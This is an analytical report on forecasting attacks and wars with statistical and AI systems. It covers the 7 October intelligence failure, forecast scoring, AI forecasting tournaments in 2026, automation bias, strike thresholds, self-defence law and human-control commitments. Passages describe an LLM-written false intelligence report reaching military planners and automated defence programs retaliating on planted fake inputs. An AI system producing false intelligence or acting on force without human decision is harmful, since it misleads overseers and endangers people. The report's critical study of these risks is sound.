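A group can attack often enough to leave a usable record even if each of its members attacks only once. V. S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist, and his colleagues built models of this kind for Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistan-based group behind the 2008 Mumbai attack, and for the Indian Mujahideen, which bombed several Indian cities. Their book *Computational Analysis of Terrorist Groups* (2012) covers about 20 years of Lashkar-e-Taiba's activity. For each month they recorded what the group did and what was happening to it, such as arrests or disputes among its leaders. A program then searched for rules of this form:

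If condition C holds in month t, the group carries out action A in month t + d with probability p.

Here d is a delay in months, and p is the share of past cases in which the action followed. These rules estimate the chance of a type of attack in a given month. They do not identify members or uncover a plan, and police cannot use a monthly estimate to decide which morning to close a railway station.

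A rule's value also depends on the base rate of attacks. Suppose a condition held in 20 months and an attack followed 16 times, so that p is 80%. This would be a striking rule for a group that attacks in one month out of ten, but nearly useless for one that attacks in three months out of four. Twenty years contain only 240 months, so a program that tries hundreds of conditions with several delays will find some impressive rules by chance. This problem is worse for the Indian Mujahideen, which had a shorter history. A convincing test would use forecasts recorded before the months they covered.

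Subrahmanian and his colleagues also used the rules to suggest policies that would prevent the conditions associated with attacks. Such policies assume that the conditions help cause the attacks, which is a stronger assumption than prediction requires. If a change in outside funding causes both leadership disputes and attacks, settling the disputes would not prevent the attacks.

### The plan Israel had before 7 October 2023

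According to a presentation that Human Rights Watch describes, Israel had been using a program since 2021 to find militants in Gaza. On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, crossed into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel could not work out when Hamas would attack from knowing who belonged to it.

Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times in late 2023 that Israeli intelligence had also obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. The document, which Israeli intelligence named "Jericho Wall", was about 40 pages long. It described a rocket barrage, drones that would knock out border cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot, but it gave no date. In March 2025 the domestic security service, Shin Bet, published a summary of its own inquiry, which found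 that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 and had not treated them as a serious threat.

A written plan does not show that anyone has decided to carry it out, and officers in the army's Gaza division said at first that they could not tell whether Hamas had adopted this one. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the Gaza division praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and advised waiting.

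The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They gave priority to Iran and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. They had also underestimated Hamas's abilities. Their worst case was a ground attack through about eight points on the border, but Hamas crossed at dozens. Each belief led them to dismiss evidence against the other. They took exercises that showed ability to be for show because they thought Hamas did not want to fight, and they considered ambitious plans unrealistic because they thought it was too weak to carry them out. Israeli analysts had discounted Egypt's preparations in 1973 in much the same way.

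Even an analyst who took the July exercise seriously might not have predicted an attack. Suppose she had put the chance of an invasion in the next few months at 1%, and thought the exercise was ten times more likely if Hamas was preparing one than if it wasn't. Her estimate would have risen to about 9%. An invasion would still have seemed unlikely, but a 9% chance of a massacre would easily have justified stationing more troops near the border. Part of the failure was therefore treating an unlikely attack as one that needed no precautions.

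Israel relied heavily on technical collection. Its border barrier had cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns, and Hamas's drones disabled many of them in the first minutes. The New York Times reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. Officials had also been reassured by intercepted calls in which Hamas members seemed to want to avoid another war. Hamas had good reason to assume that Israel was listening, and investigators later asked whether the callers had staged them. Shin Bet's summary also mentioned that it was difficult to run human sources in Gaza. Such sources might have noticed things that the sensors could not detect.

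On the night before the attack, Israeli agencies noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Similar activations had reportedly not been followed by an attack before. Commanders discussed the signs overnight but did not order a general alert. The army's inquiry concluded that Hamas had come close to attacking on earlier occasions and held back. An alert on one of those occasions would have been well founded, but it would have been recorded as a false alarm and made the next warning harder to believe.

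The published findings attribute the failure to human judgement, and there is no public evidence that anyone had asked a program to forecast the attack. The findings do not include a count of the other plans and exercises that Israeli intelligence saw and correctly dismissed. Without that count, outsiders cannot calculate how many false alarms Israel would have had to accept to catch this attack.

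## How far a stated probability can be trusted

One outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a program puts the chance of attack at 20% and the attack comes, the program may have been badly wrong, or this may have been the one time in five. Judging the program takes a long record of its forecasts and a way to score them.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses:

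P(attack | forecast = p) = p

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If a fifth of crises end in an attack, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which crisis to worry about. That takes discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the crises that end in attacks. A common measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen crisis with an attack got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen crisis without one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so a forecaster who said 2% before every attack and 1% at all other times would score 1.

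The Brier score is sensitive to both qualities:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (f − y)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given in each forecast, and y is 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two of ten crises end in attacks. A vague forecaster gives every crisis a 20% chance of attack. An overconfident one gives three crises a 95% chance and the other seven a 5% chance, and one attack occurs in each group.

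| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 20% for all ten | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 95% for three, 5% for seven | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Overconfident, toned down | 33% for three, 14% for seven | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The overconfident forecaster's ranking was informative, because attacks were more common in the group it rated higher. It still scored worse than the vague forecaster, because each confident mistake added about 0.9 to its total, while the vague forecaster's total for all ten crises was only 1.6. The forecaster in the last row keeps the same ranking but gives less extreme probabilities, and it scores better than the vague one.

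When attacks are rare, a useless forecaster can get a nearly perfect Brier score (0 is perfect). At the earlier base rate of five invasions in every thousand country-months, a program that always forecasts 0% scores 0.005. A better program might give ten of those months a 30% chance and the rest 0%. If three of the five invasions fell in those ten months, it would score 0.0041. The scores differ by only 0.0009, even though only the second program warned of any invasions.

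Ward, Greenhill and Bakke checked two of the best-known statistical models of civil war against the models' own data in *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010). If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of war, one model predicted none of the 107 outbreaks in its data, and the other predicted three of 46.

### Wars that continue and wars that begin

DARPA started the best-known American attempt at conflict forecasting, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), in 2007. It covered 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific and forecast five kinds of event, including rebellion and international crisis. Sean O'Brien, the program's manager, reported in 2010 that its best models were more than 80% accurate. But always predicting "no" would also be more than 80% accurate for any event that happens less than a fifth of the time, so O'Brien also reported precision, the share of warnings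 that were right, and recall, the share of events that the models predicted.

A program can have good precision and recall even if it fails to foresee anything new. Suppose 15 of 100 countries are at war, and next month one of those wars ends and another begins elsewhere. A program that repeats last month's list is right about 98 countries. Its precision and recall are both 93%, even though it missed the only new war.

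VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, has published monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead, first for Africa and later for the whole world. It forecasts for countries and for squares about 55 kilometres across, and its forecasts depend heavily on a place's recent history of violence. They are useful to an aid agency deciding where to store food, but less useful for warning of a first attack. The VIEWS team has run a competition on forecasting changes in violence, which a program can't win just by identifying where violence is already happening. Mueller and Rauh (2022) call predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prevention, because such outbreaks are rare.

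Forecasting violence in a country is different from forecasting an adversary's intentions. Fighting had gone on in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so a model that relied on past violence could have rated the country as dangerous every month for eight years without forecasting the invasion of 24 February 2022.

### Commercial claims about Ukraine

According to Associated Press captions from May 2024, reproduced in BTA's *Intelligence Embracing AI*, the Silicon Valley company Rhombus Power predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months in advance "with 80% certainty". In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), the company's chief executive, Anshu Roy, describes a warning in late 2021 that drew on details as small as local business transactions.

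If Rhombus did say this in October 2021, it did better than some governments. Ukraine's leaders and French military intelligence believed until shortly before the invasion that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to attack. But Roy's account appeared 17 months after the invasion. To judge the forecast, an outsider would need the dated original, its exact wording, including the predicted size and deadline of the invasion, and every other forecast the company made that year. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, so a program that reacted strongly to build-ups would have raised a false alarm then.

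The number of other alarms matters because a forecaster that raises many alarms can easily get one right. A company that gave an 80% chance of war in each of ten crises, two of which led to war, could truthfully advertise two correct predictions. Its Brier score would be 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time.

A second company, Red Horizon, says it anticipated the invasion's "escalation dynamics" 75 days ahead, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Crystal Ball*. That phrase could fit many outcomes. Seventy-five days before the invasion was 11 December 2021. Any newspaper reader could have made the same forecast by then, because The Washington Post had reported eight days earlier that American intelligence thought Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.

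The Rhombus claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?* cites it as evidence that AI has made predictions with "staggering precision", though a single 80% forecast can't show precision. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) lists reports of such commercial successes among the reasons governments are increasingly interested in AI for early warning.

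Even a forecast published in advance can be right by chance. On 25 February 2026 The Jerusalem Post published the dates on which four chatbots expected strikes on Iran. Grok correctly chose 28 February, while ChatGPT chose 3 March, Gemini 4–6 March and Claude 7 or 8 March (Çıtak, 2026, *xAI’s Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran*). If four forecasters each picked a day at random from the next fortnight, at least one would be right about a quarter of the time.

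### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best evidence on AI forecasting comes from tournaments, where the organisers record every forecast before the answer is known. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

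Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading on 20 August 2026 and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that such programs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP, and no AI had won the cup before.

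ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last polled its superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every month.

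*The copier line* measures ForecastBench forecasters against a stricter standard, the market price they were shown. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster could come close to the top by copying the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but a market price may contain very little information about an opponent's secret plan.

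The claim of rough parity seems sound for the kinds of question used in these tournaments. Metaculus gives two typical examples from spring 2026, which were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Both have a deadline, a public answer and plenty of news coverage. Tesla also doesn't plan its deliveries to mislead forecasters. An adversary's plan of attack, by contrast, is secret, and the adversary can still call it off.

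Some questions about an adversary's intentions are never answered, even after the event. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the CIA collected a great deal about Vladimir Putin's plans for Ukraine but never established when he decided to invade. Some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020 as the most likely time. A forecasting tournament could have scored predictions of whether Russian troops would cross the border by a certain date, but not of whether Putin had already decided to send them.

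Habits that forecasters learn from ordinary questions could also mislead them about an adversary's intentions. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound for a tournament with hundreds of questions, but in October 1973 it would have supported the belief that Egypt was only holding another exercise.

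### Overconfidence, contradictions and leaked answers

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among winning bots in a Metaculus survey from autumn 2025, the feature most strongly associated with a higher score was a cap that kept forecasts away from 0% and 100% (r = 0.48). This suggests that uncapped forecasts were often too extreme, though makers who add a cap may also be more careful in other ways. Metaculus's scoring also penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A cap that suits tournaments would work poorly for forecasting rare attacks. A program with a 5% floor would report a 0.5% risk of war as 5%. Across a hundred borders with that risk, its forecasts would imply about five wars when the expected number was 0.5.

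A model's forecasts can contradict one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with related questions. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could bet against both forecasts and be sure of a profit. Models with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. The method is useful for intelligence work because it doesn't require knowing what eventually happened. An agency could ask separately for the probability of an attack by June and of an attack by September. If the June figure were higher, at least one of the two would have to be wrong. A model can pass this check and still be wrong, however. It may also answer the same question differently from run to run, as the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues showed.

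Testing on past events is quicker than waiting for a tournament to finish, but the answers can leak into the test. They can leak through the model's training data, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler routes. A search limited to pages from before a certain date may still return articles updated later, or rank results by what turned out to matter. The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a test includes only questions that are already settled, and one of them asks whether something will happen by 2040, the answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be settled until 2040. A company that tests its program on famous invasions has a similar problem, because those crises were selected for ending in war.

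### The warning that nobody can score

All these methods assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When a government acts on a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have succeeded because the precautions deterred the attack, or it may have been a false alarm because nobody was planning one.

Suppose an agency issues 100 warnings, each giving a 40% chance of attack, and the government mobilises every time. Ten attacks follow. The risk may have been 40%, with mobilisation preventing three attacks out of four, or it may have been 10%, with mobilisation making no difference. The record would be the same in either case. The agency's Brier score would be 0.18, and a rival who said 10% every time would get a better score, 0.09, even if the agency's warnings had prevented 30 attacks.

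American warnings in the winter of 2021–22 that Russia would invade Ukraine are easy to score only because they failed to stop the invasion. If Putin had backed down, he would have said that he never meant to attack, and many people would have believed him.

Scoring only the warnings that didn't lead to action would skew the record toward those that governments found weakest, since they presumably act on the ones they find most convincing. Archives and defectors sometimes reveal later what an opponent intended, but this can take decades and still leave room for argument, as the dispute over 1983 shows. An agency can therefore have enough past results to judge its forecasts of elections and troop movements but almost none to judge the warnings that matter most.

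### How confidence grows on the way to the reader

Officials often see less uncertainty in a probability than there was in the human or machine analysis behind it, partly because averaging can hide disagreement. A forecast of 50% may be the average of two estimates of 50%, or of one estimate of 90% and one of 10%. In the second case, at least one analysis must have gone badly wrong, and the official would do better to ask where the analyses differ than to plan for the average.

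Agreement between models can also mislead when they rely on the same evidence. In the earlier border example, satellite pictures of massed troops were three times as likely before an attack as before a bluff, which raised the chance of attack from 10% to 25%. Suppose three models read the same pictures and all report that the evidence favours attack by three to one. An official who treats these reports as independent will multiply the ratios (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) and arrive at a 75% chance of attack, although the second and third reports add no new evidence.

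The same problem limits what agencies can gain by adding models. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging even a thousand of them removes no more than a fifth of the variance. Tournament bots have a good deal in common. In spring 2026, for example, the 12 best bots built by Metaculus all used the same news service, AskNews. Adding weaker models can also make a forecast worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best.

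Models also give reasons for their forecasts, and a well-written reason is persuasive whether or not it is true. Metaculus prompts its bots to describe one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes" before they give a probability. A competent model will make both sound plausible, so an official who saw only the scenario that ends in war would probably worry more than the probability justified.

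In the spring of 2026, a false report written with an LLM came close to causing a military confrontation, according to CNN reporting described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command used an LLM to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a description of the report as "entirely false". The report concerned a ship's cargo, which someone could check, rather than a government's intentions. The story rests on CNN's sources, and intercepting one ship would not necessarily have led to a war. Still, it shows a model's output reaching military planners as though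 it were ordinary intelligence.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how people use such advice in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look.

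After each answer, all participants except those in a control group received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the probability of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, rose to a peak of 29% as familiarity increased, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. That is plausible, but switching is only an indirect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18% of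 the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only those of these trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

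Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge they can't prove this. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between.

The other main finding is that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This 45% figure is probably too high. If the nine conditions were equally likely and four involved AI, 702 people doing five easier rounds each would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 1,592, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the person already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

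But distrusting a system can be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

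A good record can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people followed more bad advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. Officials might come to trust an agency's forecaster after it does well on hundreds of routine questions, then extend that trust to a question about an opponent's secret decision, on which the forecaster has no record.

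The experiments may also understate the problem for intent forecasts. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants sometimes couldn't see enough to check the advice. Judging a foreign leader's intentions is more like those harder rounds, in which Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often.

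## When a forecast becomes a ground for using force

An overstated probability does the most harm when it persuades a government to strike a country that was not going to attack. How large an error that takes depends on what the government thinks it could lose. Let p be the probability that an attack is coming. F is the cost of acting on a false alarm, here the cost of striking an opponent who had no plans to attack. M is the cost of a miss, the extra loss a government suffers if it does nothing and the attack comes. Striking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Striking is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

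p > F ÷ (F + M)

(The earlier rule for precautions, p × L > C, gives the same threshold if C equals F and L equals F + M.)

If a missed attack would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for striking is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or a 10% chance of attack. Suppose the true chance is 5% but a program reports 15%. The government strikes, and the expected harm is 0.95F, where F is the harm from a false alarm. Doing nothing would have had an expected harm of 0.45F. If the government struck in 100 such crises, about 95 of the strikes would hit countries that were not about to attack.

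The threshold for striking falls as the feared loss grows, so a leader who follows the formula would strike on the weakest evidence when the stakes are highest. If the leader thinks a surprise attack would be 99 times as bad as a needless war, the threshold is 1%. No government has enough past crises to test forecasts that precisely. Even 50 similar crises without an attack would be consistent with a true risk of about 6%.

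Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, suggest that governments might use machine learning to estimate the costs of a false alarm and of a missed attack, as well as the chance of attack. They observe that health officials routinely weigh false positives against false negatives, and doubt that leaders do anything so detailed before a war. Writing down both costs would at least let colleagues dispute them. But the estimates depend on how much a government values other people's lives, and a program can't learn that from troop movements.

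### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only two choices, but governments can also put forces on alert, ask the opponent what it is doing, or wait for more evidence. The table compares four choices when M is nine times F. It assumes that dispersing aircraft causes a loss of 0.1F and halves the loss from an attack. It also assumes another week of intelligence would settle the question, and that a planned attack has a one-in-five chance of coming before then.

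| Choice | Expected cost if p = 5% | Expected cost if p = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.45F | 1.35F |
| Strike now | 0.95F | 0.85F |
| Disperse aircraft | 0.33F | 0.78F |
| Wait a week, then strike only if an attack is coming | 0.09F | 0.27F |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss at both probabilities, so reporting 15% instead of 5% would do no harm here. The error changes the decision only if a government has already limited its options to striking or doing nothing. The table overstates the benefit of waiting, since a week of intelligence rarely settles what an opponent intends. It also leaves out the chance that dispersing aircraft will frighten the opponent, as in the spiral model.

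Strikes can also fail. If a strike has only a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%, because only half of M then counts in the calculation. If the strike also has a one-in-ten chance of bringing another country into the war, at a cost as great as M, the threshold rises to about 35%, more than twice the program's overstated forecast.

Just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is justified, requires a reasonable prospect of success, and a newer principle concerns the probability of escalation. A government might use a forecasting program to estimate both, but they depend on how people will react to a strike that has not happened yet, so these estimates may be no better than the program's estimate of the original threat. A government that uses one uncertain forecast to check another can become more confident without learning anything new.

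### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The opponent is making the same calculation. The economist Thomas Schelling described the result in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

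Suppose two governments each see a 2% chance that the other wants war for its own reasons. Each also believes that, among governments that do not want war, one in ten would strike if it put the chance of being attacked above 1%, another three in ten would strike above 10%, and the rest only above 50%. At 2%, the most nervous tenth would strike, so each side has to raise its forecast of the other to about 12% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1). At 12%, the next three tenths would strike too, which raises the forecast to about 41%. It stops there because the remaining governments would strike only above 50%.

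If the initial chance had been 0.5%, even the most nervous governments would have held back, and both forecasts would have stayed at 0.5%. An early error of 1.5 percentage points, shared by both sides, could therefore grow to 40 points even if neither government wants war.

This fear arises only if there is an advantage in striking first. In the threshold formula, M is the loss that a strike would avert. If each side keeps missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, a first strike averts very little, so M is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. Changing the weapons may therefore do more for safety than improving the forecast.

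No public evidence shows two governments' forecasting systems pushing each other towards war, so their effect is still theoretical. Most obviously, they could speed up escalation. When officials have to meet before each change of alert, the score might take weeks to rise from 2% to 41%, and someone might telephone the other capital in the meantime. If software on each side raised the alert as soon as its score changed, and treated the other side's alert as new evidence, the same rise could take minutes.

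Deeks and colleagues describe a similar risk in cyberspace, where states may let programs respond to attacks on their own. Two such programs could start an armed conflict between their countries before either government knew. Deeks and colleagues compare this with the 2010 stock market crash, which they attribute to automated trading systems reacting to one another. Exchanges cancelled many of the trades after that crash, but a government can't undo a strike.

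An outsider could also start the exchange on purpose. In another of their scenarios, an attacker takes over computers in a third country and uses them to attack a state that it knows has an automated defence. The attacker also plants fake chatter and forged videos, which the defending program processes. The program then retaliates against the third country, which has done nothing. The attacker could make the attack appear to come from the third country's power grid or hospitals, so that the retaliation does enough damage to provoke a war.

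Automation might also have a calming effect, as long as an enemy can avoid a response by not attacking. An article in War on the Rocks sets out the argument for automatic nuclear retaliation, which Schelling imagined as a "little black box". An enemy who knows that an attack will bring a response has less reason to test the other side's resolve. But if a system responds to forecasts, even a peaceful government can't be sure of avoiding a response, because its exercises might look like preparations for war.

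### The law on striking first

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with few exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Under customary law, the force must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative would work, and proportionate, meaning that it does not exceed what is needed to defeat the attack or threat. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before the attack has happened.

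The usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

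Some lawyers think Article 51 replaced this older rule, so that a state must wait until an attack has at least begun. Others accept force against an imminent attack, roughly on Webster's terms. A looser version allows a state to act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", even if the attack is some way off. Its supporters are thinking particularly of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, because the victim may get no later chance to act. The broadest version allows force against a serious threat that isn't imminent at all. The United States took roughly this position in its 2002 national security strategy, which defended acting even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain. Governments have generally not accepted this version. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

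A statistical forecast is a weak ground for using force under most of these readings. If the law requires an attack to have begun, no forecast can be enough. Even a forecast that works as intended has trouble meeting Webster's terms, because three months' warning leaves plenty of time to deliberate. Under the last-window test, a government would have to show that it will soon lose the chance to defend itself, and a probability of attack doesn't indicate whether it will.

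The threshold formula also permits much more than the law does. With a threshold of 10%, a government could strike on a forecast of 15% and expect to be wrong 85% of the time. The law sets no minimum percentage, but an attack that will probably never happen is hard to call imminent.

A forecast based on past cases has another weakness as legal evidence. It estimates how often governments in similar positions attacked, while the legal question is whether this government is about to. An intercepted order to attack at dawn would be much better evidence. A program that found such an order among a million messages would be very useful, but the legal case for using force would rest on the order, not on the program's estimate of the odds.

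Deeks and colleagues also doubt forecasts of conventional attacks because there are so few past cases to learn from. They suggest that governments may need to postpone building forecasting programs for such attacks until they have enough data, but are more optimistic about detecting cyberattacks, which are frequent and leave recognisable patterns.

They also warn that a state will build its own reading of the law into its software. A government that takes a broad view of self-defence would choose different training examples from one that rarely uses force. Its program might then classify the situation as meeting the legal test, and officials could mistake that result for an independent opinion.

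After a strike, other governments will want reasons, and Deeks and colleagues expect them to reject the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to". A forecast that gave only a 90% chance of attack would not help much, and might encourage officials to act on a number they did not understand. If the system also listed its evidence, such as satellite images and the opponent's behaviour in earlier crises, officials could notice what was missing. Openness can also win support, as Deeks and colleagues think it did after Israel destroyed the al-Kibar facility in Syria.

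In 2018 they thought it was science fiction for a computer to make the final decision to go to war. They worried more about programs feeding into almost every earlier step, so that a small bias in one output distorts the next. A president might then make the final choice from options that software had already narrowed. More recent scholarship treats direct machine advice on whether to go to war as close and unavoidable.

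### Which rules reach a forecast

Most existing rules apply either to weapons or to the final decision to use them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A program that estimates the chance of an attack does not select or engage a target, so the directive doesn't apply to it, even if a general orders an air strike because of its output. The directive also exempts autonomous cyber systems, which are the most likely to retaliate without waiting for a person.

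The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency's forecasting system would therefore be exempt, whoever built it. If a police force used the same system for ordinary crime, the Act could apply to that use. The developer of a general-purpose model inside the system may also have duties under the Act for that model, but they don't cover the quality of forecasts about an adversary's intentions.

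Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis by American intelligence agencies, does apply to forecasts, whether or not a computer helped produce them. It requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. However, its scale of probability words would not reveal the error in the opening example. On that scale, "very unlikely" covers anything from 5% to 20%, so the president can receive the same words for a true 5% and a reported 15%, although only the second is above a threshold of 10%. The directive also covers only intelligence products, which may not include a military planning tool that predicts enemy moves.

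A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 came closer to addressing the problem. It barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis that relied solely on AI unless they warned the reader. The CIA could still have circulated the report it generated with AI alone, but only with that warning. The framework also required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, and it is uncertain how far the framework still binds anyone. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models suggests fewer checks.

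*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) records the broadest international text, a declaration that covers military AI in general, including systems that only support decisions. States that endorse it agree to train users to resist automation bias and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. Those terms would fit a military system that forecasts intentions well, but the declaration isn't legally binding, and a civilian intelligence agency could argue that its own system isn't military. By late 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

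### Human control of nuclear weapons

Only some commitments on nuclear weapons cover the information behind a decision. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul in September 2024 adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that called for human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. "Informing" would plausibly include a warning that the other side is about to launch. China did not adopt the blueprint.

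Two months later, Xi Jinping and President Biden reached a narrower agreement. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House statement that both leaders affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither side had feared that the other was about to hand over control. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that he called the principle "a good place to start". Under this wording, a leader could still order a launch based entirely on a machine's forecast.

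In November 2026 the two governments appeared to extend the principle to other military action, but the evidence is mostly one official's account. The day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it presents this as his view rather than an agreement and doesn't mention military decisions (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

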